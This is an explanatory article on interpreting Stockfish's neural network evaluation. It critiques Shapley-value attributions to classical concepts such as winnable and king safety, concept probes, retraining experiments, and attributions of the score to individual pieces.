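In the top row, the classical case, winnable alone predicts little because two effects partly cancel. Winnable tends to be negative when White is ahead, but it is also part of the score, so it tends to be lower when the score is lower. In the bottom row, the evaluator does not use winnable. Without the second effect, winnable is a better proxy for the total, and its share rises from 7.1% to 12.5%.

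The study doesn't report the real correlations, so the example can't show how much of the network's 0.187 for winnable comes from correlation with other terms. But it shows that a high Shapley value for winnable doesn't mean the network evaluates how hard an advantage is to convert. Winnable's second place may mostly reflect agreement about who is ahead. Pálsson calls winnable a dynamic concept and counts its high value as evidence that the network emphasises such concepts, but passed pawns are much better evidence for that.

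Winnable also has its own row because of a decision about how to organise the code. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200609-1611* (2020) records that in June 2020 a developer merged several pieces of code, including the scale factor for drawish endings and an adjustment called initiative, into one function called "winnable". The entry is marked "No functional change". An attribution based on the older divisions would have listed different concepts, and so produced a different table, for the same scores.

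Winnable usually pulls the score towards zero, so with fixed weights its classical value would normally be negative. The published value in the table is +0.147, which also suggests that the program fitted a new regression for every coalition.

The shares of the other concepts also depend on winnable. Removing its row and rescaling the rest to total 100% raises material's share to 73% for the network and 67% for the classical evaluation. The network would then depend more on material than the classical evaluation does, the opposite of the paper's conclusion. The network's share would still be higher for passed pawns (9.8% against 5.3%) and lower for king safety (3.4% against 10.1%).

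Removing winnable as a concept requires recalculating the Shapley values with the other 12, not just deleting its row from the table. The recalculation would divide winnable's credit among the others, probably giving most of it to material, but the table doesn't show what the split would be. The study could easily add this recalculation. Another option is to replace winnable with its complexity score, which the code computes from the pawns, the kings and whether any other pieces are left, without using the total.

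### What the low value for king safety can mean

King safety has a much smaller share of the attribution in the network than in the hand-written evaluator, however the shares are counted. The table can't show why, because two quite different networks would give the same value.

The first kind of network uses something close to the classical term but gives it a low weight. A player who learned from it would worry less about exposed kings. The second kind weights king safety as heavily as the classical evaluation does but measures it differently. Suppose that its own measure accounts for 8.6% of the variation in its scores, the same share as in the classical evaluation, and is unrelated to the other concepts. If this measure has a correlation of 0.47 with the classical term, the classical term is credited with 0.47² × 8.6%, or 1.9%, which is the published value. The rest of the variation due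 to king safety would count as unexplained.

Pálsson and Björnsson favour the second explanation because, they argue, the network couldn't otherwise judge attacks as well as it does. Their evidence for this comes from individual positions, not the Shapley values. The regression supports only the weaker claim that the classical king-safety term predicts the network's score poorly.

In the thesis, Pálsson suggests using this result to adjust the classical king-safety term so that it imitates the network better. Stockfish had already dropped the classical evaluation by the time the thesis appeared in October 2024, but the idea could still help researchers who want a better definition of king safety for studying other networks. They could change the term's components one at a time and see which version explains more of the network's score.

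### A second surrogate with simpler features

The classical terms combine many small judgements, so a coefficient for "imbalance" doesn't tell a player much. Pálsson and Björnsson therefore fitted another linear surrogate to the network's score, using features that anyone can check on the board. Its chart shows 23 features:

- the difference between the two sides in the number of queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns
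- for White and Black separately, whether the side has a pair of bishops, a pair of knights, doubled pawns, isolated pawns, connected rooks or control of an open file
- whether both sides contest an open file
- five classical terms: king safety, threats, passed pawns, mobility and space

According to this surrogate, the network gives a side a higher score, other things being equal, for having two bishops, controlling an open file, connecting its rooks or facing doubled pawns, and a lower score for having isolated pawns. All of this agrees with standard chess advice.

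The surrogate already counts each bishop and knight, so the coefficient for a pair measures only how the second piece's value differs from the first's. The coefficient for the bishop pair is positive, so two bishops are worth more than twice one bishop. The coefficient for the knight pair appears to be negative, because the chart seems to be ordered by coefficient and places White's knight pair among the features that lower White's score. A second knight is therefore still an advantage, but a slightly smaller one than the first.

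The simpler surrogate shows that the network does count the extra value of having two bishops, even though imbalance has a ratio of only 0.524 in the Shapley table. Imbalance also includes many other adjustments for combinations of pieces, and the network may value those differently.

Space is surprisingly near the bottom of the same chart. Its coefficient is apparently negative, meaning that more space for White goes with a slightly lower score once the other features are in the regression. This needn't mean that the network treats space as a disadvantage. A side with more space often has more mobility, and when two features overlap, a regression can overestimate the coefficient of one and compensate with a negative coefficient on the other. The Shapley value for space is only 0.002, so it provides little information for estimating its coefficient.

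Like the classical weights, these coefficients aren't shares of importance, because even a rare yes-or-no feature can have a large coefficient. The study gives no Shapley values or R² for this surrogate. The chart doesn't include winnable, so an R² almost as high as the first fit's would have shown that the concepts can explain the network without it.

The paper's list of features also mistakenly describes doubled pawns as "True if * has a bishop pair". The mistake is probably only in the description, because the regression gave doubled pawns and the bishop pair coefficients of opposite sign, which it couldn't have done if the code had defined them identically.

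### A vocabulary from one of the two evaluators

All 13 concepts in the Shapley table come from the classical evaluation, so the comparison favors that evaluation. Its R² is almost 1 by construction, and the network's can only be lower. Any chess knowledge that the network encodes differently counts as unexplained, even if it is more accurate or closer to how a grandmaster thinks.

Suppose the roles were reversed, and a researcher explained both evaluations using 13 quantities from inside the network that add up exactly to its score. The network's R² would be 1, and the classical evaluation's would be lower, perhaps much lower. Nobody would conclude from this that the classical evaluation contained knowledge beyond human understanding.

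For the same reason, the unexplained part of the network's score may be familiar to chess players. Beginners understand "White can capture the queen next move", but the classical code has no term for it, because it leaves immediate captures to the search and mostly ignores whose turn it is until the end, when it reverses the sign for Black. A concept for undefended pieces that the player to move can capture would be easy to compute and might raise the R² considerably.

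A fairer comparison would use concepts from neither evaluator, such as terms from another engine or features that chess teachers choose, and report the R² for both scores. The classical evaluation would then no longer be a perfect reference case. If these concepts explained the two scores about equally well, the low fidelity of 0.497 would mostly reflect the original choice of concepts. The second surrogate partly addresses this, but it keeps five classical terms, and the study reports its results only for the network.

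Pálsson and Björnsson call for more intricate concepts in future work, particularly for king safety. Adding concepts would raise the R², but closely related ones, such as pawn shelter and open lines near the king, would split the credit for king safety unless the researchers grouped them.

### Knowledge that favours neither side

The classical concepts measure differences between the two sides, which are positive if White has the better pawns or the safer king and negative if Black does. A linear surrogate adds these differences up, so it cannot represent well any knowledge that concerns how much an advantage is worth but favours neither side.

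The best-known example is an ending in which each side has one bishop and the bishops move on opposite colours. Such endings are often drawn even when one side is a pawn or two ahead. The 2022 code multiplies the endgame total by 22/64 if no other pieces are left, the leading side has one passed pawn, and there are pawns on both flanks. Without the other adjustments, a total of ±200 becomes about ±69.

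Suppose a researcher adds a yes-or-no feature for opposite-coloured bishops to the surrogate. It should lower the score by 131 in the first position and raise it by 131 in the second. If White and Black are ahead equally often, the best coefficient is zero and the feature gets no credit, even if the evaluator handles these endings perfectly.

The simpler surrogate contains one feature of this kind, the contested open file. In the chart it comes between the features that help Black and those that help White, so its coefficient must be close to zero. Since the feature favours neither side, its coefficient would be close to zero whether or not the network used it to judge positions.

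Among the 13 classical terms, only winnable is designed to encode such knowledge. It can do so in a linear model because the code has already combined the drawish features with the total and given the result a sign. But because winnable depends on that total, its Shapley value is the least informative about the network.

A better test would be to fit the surrogate separately to endings with opposite-coloured bishops and to otherwise similar endings with bishops on the same colour, then compare the slopes. If an extra pawn raised the network's score by only 40 centipawns in the opposite-coloured endings but by 100 in the others, the network would have learned that opposite-coloured endings are hard to win, although no single coefficient in the original surrogate could show it.

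## Checking the attribution against probes, test positions and retrained networks

The Shapley values don't show whether Stockfish's network makes little use of king safety and threats or computes them differently from the hand-written terms. Other evidence comes from the numbers inside the network, from positions where the evaluators disagree, and from networks trained without certain positions.

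### Reading concepts from the first layer

A concept probe predicts a concept from the numbers inside the network, the reverse of the surrogate model's direction. If the probe is accurate on new positions, those numbers contain information about the concept, though the later layers may not use it.

The probes in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* are ridge regressions, which choose the weights that minimise

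sum of squared errors + α × sum of squared weights

The second part keeps the weights small, so the probe doesn't fit chance patterns in the data. The researchers tried ten values of α between 0.01 and 1,000 for each probe and measured R² by cross-validation over five splits of the data.

They probed the raw inputs and the first hidden layer for eight of the 13 classical terms. They did not probe the later layers because those compress the information much more and differ between the eight buckets.

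Material had the highest R², and threats and king safety had the lowest. All eight terms were easier to predict from the hidden layer than from the inputs, though R² more than quadrupled for winnable and hardly changed for space. The researchers conclude that the network learns to represent these concepts. They also see a link to the Shapley values, where winnable ranks second and space last among the eight terms.

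The rise from inputs to hidden layer is weaker evidence than it seems. Before clipping, each first-layer number is a weighted sum of the inputs, so a linear probe on these numbers can't express anything that a linear probe on the inputs couldn't. Any improvement must come from the clipping or from having fewer weights to estimate. The two views of the board have 45,056 inputs between them, many of which are rarely switched on, but only 2,048 first-layer numbers, so 100,000 positions give much more reliable weight estimates for a probe on the first layer. Running the same probe on a network with random weights would show how much of the rise comes from training.

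A further problem with Winnable is that it depends on the total score, so a probe can predict part of it from any network that estimates who is ahead.

The low R² for king safety and threats makes it less likely that the network computes something close to the hand-written terms in its first layer and then gives them little weight, since the probes should have found them there. The result is equally consistent with a network that does not use king safety and one that measures it differently. A linear probe on the first layer could also miss a term that the network computes later.

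### The pattern over the eight buckets

The researchers repeated the first-layer probes for each bucket. Material was easy to predict in all of them. Passed pawns and winnable became easier to predict as pieces left the board. King safety and threats were hard to predict in every bucket, though less so with many pieces on the board and in bucket 1, which covers positions with five to eight pieces.

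Pálsson interprets the trend for winnable and passed pawns as these concepts becoming more relevant to the model in the endgame. The probes don't test this interpretation, though it would make sense in chess. All eight buckets share the same first layer, so the differences in their probe results come from the positions, not from separately trained weights. R² also depends on how much a concept varies. Most positions with 30 pieces have no passed pawns, so a probe has little variation to predict, while a passed pawn may be the main feature of a six-piece ending.

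### Four positions where the evaluators disagree

The researchers also searched their 100,000 positions for cases where the two evaluators gave a clear advantage to opposite sides. They looked through these by hand and published four examples. In the table, K is a king, Q a queen, R a rook, B a bishop and N a knight.

| Theme | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Knight fork | Kg1, Ra3, Ne4, pawns b2, d5, g5, h6 | Kg8, Rb8, Rd7, pawns d4, d6, f4, g6, h7 |
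| Promotion with check | Kg6, pawns g2, h6 | Kc7, pawn b3 |
| Black attacks | Kc1, Qb2, Rd1, pawns b3, d6, f5, g4, h4 | Kh7, Qa3, Ra8, pawns f7, g7, h6 |
| White attacks | Kg1, Qb2, Re1, Rf1, Bb5, Ng5, pawns a4, f4, g2, h3 | Kc8, Qd6, Rf8, Rg8, Bb7, Na5, pawns a7, b6, d5, e6, f5, g6, h7 |

In the first position, White is behind by 12 points to 15 on the beginner's count. But White's knight can go to f6, where it attacks both the king on g8 and the rook on d7. Black has to move the king, and White takes the rook. The network's static score already favours White, while the classical score doesn't. The classical threats term mostly counts attacks already on the board, and here the knight needs one more move to attack the king and rook.

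In the second position it is Black's turn, and each side needs two moves to promote a pawn. Black pushes to b2, White pushes to h7, and Black then promotes on b1 with check along the diagonal to g6. White has to answer the check instead of promoting. The network's evaluation favors Black, who is winning. The classical evaluation doesn't reflect this, and its passed-pawn term rewards a king close to its own pawn's path, which helps White here.

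The last two positions concern king safety. In both, the classical evaluation favors the attacker, mainly because of its king-safety term, while the network slightly favors the defender. The defender has two extra pawns in the third position and three in the fourth.

The king-safety formula helps explain the classical scores. In both positions the attacker can safely check with a rook on the open c-file, on c8 in the third position and on c1 in the fourth. A safe rook check adds 1,071 to king danger, which by itself would give a middlegame penalty of 1,071² / 4,096, or about 280 points. But a check isn't necessarily a serious threat. In the third position, for example, the queens attack each other, so an exchange could soon remove much of the danger. The researchers report more generally that the classical evaluation often overestimates the danger when a rook or queen can attack the king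 immediately.

### What selected positions can't show

The first two examples show that the network's static score can reflect tactics that the classical evaluation leaves to the search. The low Shapley value for threats therefore doesn't mean that the network fails to account for them. The evidence on king safety is less conclusive, because the network would produce the same assessments if it evaluated the two attacks correctly or if it gave little weight to attacks in general and favored the side with more pawns.

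The selection also favours the conclusion that the classical evaluator overvalues attacks. Pálsson describes looking for positions where the evaluators disagreed and the classical score came mainly from king safety. Suppose an attack is really worth 100 centipawns and each evaluator independently values it at either 0 or 200, with equal probability, so both are right on average. If a researcher keeps only the positions where the classical value is 200 and the network's is 0, the classical evaluation will be too high in every one. The opposite selection would make the network look too optimistic about attacks.

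The study doesn't report how many positions passed the filter or how often each evaluator was right. A deep search could score all the disagreements, including those where only the network favoured the attacker. That would show whether the classical evaluation overestimates attacks or just makes larger errors in both directions.

Small changes to the positions would test the explanation more directly. In the first example, moving the black rook from d7 to c7 removes the fork but leaves the material unchanged. If the network's score for White then fell sharply, the fork would be a likely reason for the original score. For king safety, a researcher could move one of the defender's pawns away from the king in many positions and record how each score changes.

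### Retraining the network without a concept

In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (2024), Pálsson and Björnsson tested whether probe accuracy indicates how important a concept is. They trained a regular Stockfish 15.1 network and six restricted ones, each without any training position that contained a particular concept. For example, one network never received a position in which only one side had a pair of bishops. Each removal reduced the training data by less than 14%.

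Each restricted network then played 9,000 games against the regular one, divided equally between search depths of 14, 15 and 16 half-moves. The researchers used the loss in Elo as the measure of importance:

| Withheld positions | Score against the regular network | Elo lost |
|---|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 45.51% | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
| Only one side has a bishop pair | 46.91% | 21.7 ± 3.6 |
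| Only one side has a rook pair | 48.33% | 11.7 ± 3.4 |
| Only one side has a knight pair | 48.57% | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 49.04% | 6.7 ± 3.3 |
| Exactly five pawns are on dark squares | 49.74% | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

The last concept was a control that should not affect who is winning, and withholding it had no significant effect. The order of the other concepts mostly agrees with chess theory, which values the bishop pair much more than the knight pair.

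The experiment also found a loss in strength for opposite-coloured bishops. A linear surrogate would give these bishops almost no credit because they favour neither side.

The network retrained without the bishop-pair positions undervalued the second bishop, and the one retrained without the knight-pair positions overvalued the second knight. Withholding positions where only one side had a queen lowered the queen's value by only about half a pawn. The 31.6 Elo loss therefore comes from judging queens less accurately in unbalanced positions, and a network that didn't value queens at all would lose far more.

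### How well probes predict importance

Pálsson and Björnsson then trained probes for the same six concepts on one million positions from Lichess games. They compared ridge probes with two more flexible kinds, one made of decision trees and one a small neural network. Each dataset had equal numbers of positions with and without the concept, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

They calculated how strongly the Elo loss correlated with a probe's accuracy on the regular network. They did the same for how much that accuracy exceeded the accuracy on the restricted network, and for how much it exceeded the accuracy on an untrained network.

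| Probe | Accuracy on the regular network | Difference from the restricted network | Difference from an untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Decision trees | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.72 |

Accuracy alone correlated only moderately with importance. The bishop pair and the knight pair had nearly identical accuracies, but withholding the bishop pair lowered Elo about twice as much. The drop in accuracy after withholding a concept predicted importance better, especially with the neural probe. Predictions of the Elo loss for a concept left out of the fit were off by an average of 3.7 Elo when based on this drop, compared with 8.8 when based on the neural probe's accuracy alone.

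These correlations come from only six concepts, so a correlation must be above about 0.81 to be statistically distinguishable from zero at the 5% level. Only the figures in the middle column exceed that threshold, but the sample is too small to establish that one kind of probe is better than another.

A separate experiment suggests that linear probes can miss information a network has encoded. The researchers trained a network to compress a chess position into 32 numbers and then reconstruct it. As training went on, a linear probe on the 32 numbers became worse at predicting whether White had a queen. The reconstruction still contained the queen, so the 32 numbers must have encoded it in a form the linear probe couldn't detect. The neural probe followed the real trend more closely.

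This weakens the 2023 results for king safety and threats, which came from ridge probes. The first layer is much less compressed than a layer of 32 numbers, but the network could still store attacks on the king in a non-linear form. A neural probe for the same two terms would be a simple next step.

### Why lost Elo is a more direct measure

R² can credit a concept that is only a proxy for another, and it counts errors that don't matter in practice. If White is a queen ahead, an error of 100 centipawns adds to the squared error but rarely affects the result, while in a level position an error of 10 centipawns can change the engine's move. The Elo test changes what the network can learn and measures whether it then plays worse.

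Removing positions from the training data also removes whatever else the network could have learned from them, as Pálsson and Björnsson acknowledge. The network may partly reconstruct the missing knowledge from similar positions, as it did with the queen's value, and the search may correct some of its mistakes. The Elo loss therefore measures how much having the removed positions in the training data helps an engine that also searches.

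None of the six concepts is among the 13 terms in the Shapley table. The queen and pair concepts overlap with material and imbalance, and opposite-coloured bishops are one input to winnable. The experiment didn't test king safety, threats or passed pawns, so it can't confirm or correct their Shapley values.

Repeating the experiment for king safety would be difficult because every position has some degree of king safety, whereas a position either has a bishop pair or doesn't. Researchers could withhold all positions with a king danger above 1,000 from training, but those positions would also contain many of the sacrifices, checks and mating attacks in the data. If the retrained network played worse, the loss in strength could come from missing any of these.

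### The same terms in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues had already probed AlphaZero for the hand-written terms of Stockfish 8, an older version than the one in the 2023 study. They used linear probes and favoured solutions that relied on only a few of the 16,384 numbers in each layer. They trained a separate probe for each concept at each layer, and at many stages of training, using up to 100,000 positions from human games.

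A probe on the tenth of AlphaZero's 20 layers predicted Stockfish 8's total score with an R² above 0.75. The threats term was harder to predict, as it was in Stockfish's network, but probes for specific threats, such as whether the opponent can capture a queen or give checkmate, were accurate. AlphaZero's network therefore contained information about threats, even though it didn't closely match Stockfish's combined term.

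The researchers suggest that AlphaZero may value the various threats differently from Stockfish's formula, or may spread the information over more numbers than the probe could use. In either case, a network could detect threats well and still score poorly on the threats term. The same may be true of Stockfish's network, and probes for specific threats could test this.

McGrath and colleagues also used six Stockfish terms to predict AlphaZero's assessment of positions. Material became important first, followed by king safety, threats and mobility after about 32,000 training steps. Space had a low weight and imbalance had a small negative one. King safety seems to matter more in this regression than in the Shapley table for Stockfish's network, but the results aren't directly comparable because the AlphaZero regression used an older king-safety formula, left out the winnable and passed-pawn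 terms, and reported weights instead of shares of R².

Before seeing these results, the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik compared games between successive versions of AlphaZero. He thought the main difference between the versions at 32,000 and 64,000 training steps was king safety. The earlier version sometimes overestimated its own attacks, which resembles the classical evaluation's error in the last two example positions. His assessment independently supports the idea that a network can learn to judge attacks better, though it concerns AlphaZero, not Stockfish.

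### Can a network learn threats without learning to choose moves?

AlphaZero's network evaluates the position and assigns a probability to each move. McGrath and colleagues found that information about the opponent's mating threats increased from layer to layer. They linked this to the training for move probabilities, which indirectly rewards the network for predicting the consequences of its moves.

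*Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* objects that Stockfish's network learned to detect forks and promotions without any training in choosing moves. This refutes the claim that such training is necessary, but it is consistent with the narrower claim McGrath and colleagues made, that AlphaZero's training had led to at least one move of look-ahead in its network.

The two networks are also more alike than the objection suggests, because AlphaZero learns its move probabilities from search results and Stockfish's network learns its scores mostly from search results too. A network trained only on the final results of games would better test whether a network can learn tactics without any search results.

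### Human concepts in deeper layers

The 2023 probes went no deeper than the first hidden layer of a small network. Recent studies of larger chess networks reach conflicting conclusions about what happens to human concepts in deeper layers.

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* tested layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of an 18-layer transformer for six strategic concepts, including knight outposts and control of the centre. Accuracy fell in the deeper layers, typically to 50–65% by layer 15. The authors conclude that the network's representations become less human-like as they become more useful for winning.

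The data can't fully support that conclusion. The standard-chess probes use only 1,500 positions, and the neural probe did worse than the simpler ones. That may reflect the difficulty of training the probe on so few examples more than it reflects the network. Accuracy can also fall because the information has changed form, as the compression experiment showed.

Other researchers have found recognisable concepts in late layers. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke down the calculations in a Leela Chess Zero network into a large set of features, only a few of which are active on any one square. They checked some of these features against chess rules, including one in layer 13, near the end of the network, that marks squares where the player's queen or rook could give check. The rule held for 64.5% of the squares where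 the feature was active, and the feature was active on 75.2% of the squares that satisfied the rule. These are selected examples, so they show that some human concepts remain in late layers, but not how much of the calculation those concepts explain.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, used Stockfish 8's king-safety and threats terms in a different way. They converted the numbers in each layer of another Leela network into move probabilities, as if that layer were the last. They then calculated how the moves would change each concept on average:

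average change = Σ (probability of the move) × (concept after the move − concept before it)

If a layer gives a 70% probability to a move that raises king safety by 20 and 30% to one that lowers it by 10, the average change is 14 − 3 = +11. The early and middle layers tended to give higher probability to moves that created threats and exposed the opponent's king. Later layers gave increasing probability to moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

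This shift sometimes made the network reject a winning move that an earlier layer had preferred. Sandmann and colleagues therefore changed the numbers in layer 13 to put less emphasis on reducing the opponent's threats. The network then solved 92.4% of chess puzzles, up from 88.6%. In a separate set of puzzles where the network had rejected the correct move, the change recovered 71.7% of the solutions.

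This is stronger evidence than a probe gives, because the researchers changed the network's calculations and observed the effect on its moves. It shows that a hand-written term can help identify something that influences a network, even if the network doesn't compute that exact term. However, the improvement applies to puzzles, where the right move is often a sacrifice, and less caution could weaken its play in ordinary games.

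*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) studies Maia-3, a network that imitates human players. Maia-3 takes the player's rating as an input, so Litman could raise its level of play without changing any weights. The network has 128 attention heads, which pass information between squares. For each rating, Litman switched the heads off one at a time and measured how much each one affected a given move.

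Between ratings of 700 and 2500, the average depth of the heads that mattered for knight forks of king and queen increased by 0.88 layers in an eight-layer network. For forks by other pieces, it increased by 0.52 to 0.55 layers. Deeper layers therefore contributed more at higher ratings, even to a tactic familiar to club players. The average depth also increased for blunders, by 0.21 to 0.32 layers, so deeper processing doesn't always mean a better move.

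Litman also edited the positions, for example by moving the enemy king so that a fork became an attack on the queen alone. The four Stockfish examples need the same kind of control.

These networks choose moves and have many layers, so findings about them may not carry over to Stockfish's, which gives only a score. If probes found king safety in the first layer of the 14.1 network but not in the eight numbers of the second layer, the network might have discarded it or combined it with everything else that affects the score.

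## Attributing the score to pieces instead of concepts

The results of a study of concepts depend on which concepts the researcher chooses and how a program computes them. Pieces need no definitions, so several researchers have divided the engine's score among the pieces instead. Some estimate the average value of each kind of piece, and others estimate how much each piece contributes to the score of one position.

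### What a queen is worth on average

Average values need only a regression. For every position, subtract the number of Black's queens from the number of White's, do the same for the other pieces, and fit

score = constant + q × queens + r × rooks + b × bishops + n × knights + p × pawns

The coefficient *q* is the change in score that goes with one extra queen if the other counts stay the same. Dividing *q* by *p* gives that change in pawns.

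*Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* reports this regression for both evaluators of Stockfish 14.1. Both sets of piece values are close to the ones beginners learn. The classical evaluator's values are slightly higher, especially for the queen, and the network's are slightly lower.

These values are ratios to the pawn's coefficient, so the queen's value could also be low because the pawn's coefficient is high. If the queen's coefficient were 900 in both regressions, but the pawn's were 100 in the first and 110 in the second, the queen would be worth 9 pawns in the first and 8.2 in the second. Tactics may also lower the queen's average value, because the network probably discounts an extra queen that the opponent is about to capture.

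In both evaluators, the gap between pawns and the other pieces narrows as the game goes on. Pálsson and Björnsson suggest that pawns become more important in the endgame, where a single extra pawn often decides the game.

*Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) similarly used piece counts from AlphaZero's games against itself. It valued a knight at 3.05 pawns, a bishop at 3.33, a rook at 5.63 and a queen at 9.5. The values were quite different under altered rules that gave pawns more moves.

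### Removing one piece and scoring again

An average is a poor guide to the value of a particular rook stuck behind its own pawns. To value that rook, Stockfish's diagnostic display removes it, evaluates the position again and puts it back (Sobczyk, 2021, *Change trace with NNUE eval support*). The rook's value is the original score minus the score without it, both from White's point of view. Stockfish's code does this for every piece except the kings. It uses only the network's static score and doesn't check whether the resulting position is legal.

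In the June 2021 example position, White's queen is worth +12.4 pawns and Black's only −5.04. Black's bishop on g7 is worth −3.32, but the one on e8, which White's queen pins to the king, is worth just −1.62.

Black's pawn on h4 has a value of +1.17, so it helps White. This makes sense to a player, because the pawn blocks Black's rook on h5 from attacking White's king on h1. But the value comes from a board without the pawn, and the rules forbid that position because it is Black's turn and Black could capture the king.

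Removing a piece can also change which of the network's final layers the program uses. The example is in bucket 6, and removing any one piece moves it to bucket 5. The effect is probably small here, because the display shows a score of +1.60 for the full board with bucket 5, compared with +1.54 with bucket 6.

The values don't add up to the score. Their sum is about +16.2 pawns, against a network score of +1.54. Two simple endings show why. White has two pieces and a king against a lone king, and a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5:

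| White's pieces | Result with both | Result with only one | Value by removal | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop and knight | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 each | 0.25 each |
| Two rooks | 1 | 1 | 0 each | 0.25 each |

A bishop and a knight can force checkmate together, but neither can do it alone. Removing either one loses the whole advantage, so the removal method counts the advantage twice, once for each piece. With two rooks, either could win alone, so removing one changes nothing and the method credits neither. The Shapley value also uses boards where the other piece is missing, and its two shares always add up to the advantage of 0.5.

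*MinShap* (2026) treats positive shares in cases like the second as a drawback of Shapley values. Which value is better depends on the question. The removal value of 0 is what a player needs to know whether one rook is dispensable, but someone asking why White is winning would find it odd if neither rook counted.

Lichess' *The REAL value of chess pieces*, a blog post by the developer of a browser extension, describes a tool that values a piece by removing it and searching 20 half-moves deep. In one puzzle, a Black pawn had a negative value because White was ahead by 10 pawns with it on the board, and the game would have been a draw without it. A bishop in the same position got a meaningless value because removing it left an invalid board.

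### Shapley values for single pieces

Spinnato calculates Shapley values for the pieces in one position. Every piece except the kings is a player in the cooperative game. A coalition's worth is White's win probability when only its pieces and the two kings are on the board, with the side to move and the castling rights unchanged.

Lichess's formula converts the engine's centipawns into this probability. Without this step, a few extreme scores could dominate the average. Stockfish's FAQ, for example, gives 200 pawns as the score for reaching an ending listed as a win in its tables of solved positions. Removing pieces produces many such endings. With only the kings left, the game is a draw and the probability is 0.5. The pieces' Shapley values therefore add up to White's win probability minus 0.5.

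The smallest example has White's king and rooks on e4 and e3 against Black's king and queen. Removing pieces in every combination gives eight boards, with these win probabilities for White:

| White's rooks | With Black's queen | Without the queen |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 50% | 99.7% |
| Only the one on e4 | 27.7% | 98.3% |
| Only the one on e3 | 28.3% | 98% |
| Neither | 1.7% | 50% |

Adding the queen lowers White's chances by 48.3 points on an empty board, by about 70 if one rook is already there, and by 49.7 if both are. These cases are equally likely in a random order, so the queen's Shapley value is the average drop of 56 points, or −0.56. Each rook gets +0.28, so the three values add up to zero. Removing one piece at a time instead gives −0.50 for the queen and +0.22 for each rook, which add up to −0.06 even though the position is level.

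For positions with more pieces, Spinnato used a sampling program that evaluated up to 10,000 boards. Stockfish 17.1 searched the original position for 5 seconds and each of the other boards for 0.1 seconds. If a board was illegal, for instance because the player to move was already giving check, the program gave the move to the other side. If the board was still illegal, the program set the win probability to 0.5.

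Both repairs can distort the values. On the June 2021 board without the h4-pawn, one repair would let White move first and get the king to safety. The other, the fallback of 0.5, treats a board as level even if one side is a queen ahead. Spinnato doesn't report how often the program needed either repair.

### The trapped rook and other examples

In three of Spinnato's examples the two sides have the same number of pawns and one other piece each:

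| Position | White's win probability | White's piece | Black's piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trapped rook | 0.975 | Rook, +0.56 | Rook, −0.32 |
| Strong bishop | 0.811 | Bishop, +0.36 | Knight, −0.26 |
| Strong knight | 0.113 | Bishop, +0.27 | Knight, −0.40 |

In the first, pawns restrict Black's rook on b5, while White's rook on b2 has more freedom. Spinnato attributes the gap between 0.32 and 0.56 to this difference. In the second, a bishop outmanoeuvres a knight by switching from one side of the board to the other. In the third, White's bishop has few good squares and Black's knight dominates.

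These values agree with how a strong player would describe the positions, but partly because of the arithmetic. The values have to reflect who is ahead, so when material is equal, the winning side's pieces must get more credit in total. In all three positions, the more valuable piece belongs to the winning side. The division of the extra credit between that piece and the pawns is the informative part.

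The gap between the rooks may also have a cause unrelated to the trap. They stand on the same file, with only White's pawn on b3 between them. On any board without that pawn, the player to move can take the other rook without losing anything in return, which raises the value of one rook and lowers that of the other. Repeating the calculation with the other side to move would be a simple control for this. Black's rook is also free on many boards where Black's pawns are missing, so 0.32 is an average over trapped and untrapped rooks.

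The method can also find pieces that hurt their own side. In a position that is winning for Black, a white pawn on f4 is worth −0.16, because White could give checkmate on several of the boards without it. In another position, White's bishop pins Black's queen, and the queen is worth less to Black (0.23) than a rook (0.27).

A win probability doesn't measure how quickly a side wins. In a puzzle where White mates in two moves, White's knight gets only +0.02, and Spinnato suggests that solvers can ignore pieces with such low values. That works in this puzzle, but a piece needed for the mate in two would also get a low value if White could win slowly without it.

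### Stockfish and Leela on the same position

Spinnato also compared Stockfish with Leela Chess Zero on a position from a 2018 game between Stockfish and AlphaZero. The largest disagreement was over White's rook on f6 and Black's queen on h8:

| | White's win probability | Rook on f6 | Queen on h8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 17.1 | 0.906 | +0.41 | −0.30 |
| Leela 0.31.2 | 0.671 | +0.35 | −0.35 |

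Stockfish's evaluation gives the rook more weight than the queen, while Leela's weights them equally. Together the two pieces account for 0.11 of the 0.235 difference in win probability, or almost half.

Some of the difference may come from the conversion, since the same formula converts both engines' centipawns into probabilities even though their scales differ. Sampling also adds uncertainty. The position has 16 pieces besides the kings, so there are 65,536 possible boards, and the program evaluated at most 15% of them. Without margins of error, it is hard to know whether gaps of 0.05 or 0.06 would appear again in a second run.

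### Pieces or concepts

The two kinds of attribution answer different questions:

| | Concepts (2023 study) | Pieces (Spinnato) |
|---|---|---|
| What it divides | Variation in scores over 100,000 positions | White's win probability in one position |
| Score | Static | After a short search |
| Contributors | 13 terms from the classical evaluation | Every piece except the kings |
| Boards | Positions from games | Mostly boards that never occurred |
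| Unexplained part | About half by the reported R², for the network | None |

A player who wants to know why Stockfish prefers White in a particular game can use only attribution to pieces. This method also avoids the bias towards the classical evaluation, because the pieces don't come from either evaluator. It uses search to account for forks and captures, so the values describe the whole engine and can't show what the network itself has learned.

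The values add up to the score by construction, even for an engine that scores positions at random, so the lack of an unexplained part is less of an advantage than it seems. The low R² in the 2023 study at least shows that the concepts miss something.

Piece values also don't show why a piece contributes what it does. A queen worth +0.58 may be attacking the king, pinning a rook or adding material. The player has to work this out from the board, and a beginner may not be able to. Concepts such as king safety provide the reason, but they may not match what the network computes.

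Researchers could combine the two by calculating the classical terms on the same reduced boards. If removing a pawn in front of the king lowered both the network's score and the king-safety term, but barely changed any other term except material, king safety would be a plausible reason for the pawn's value.

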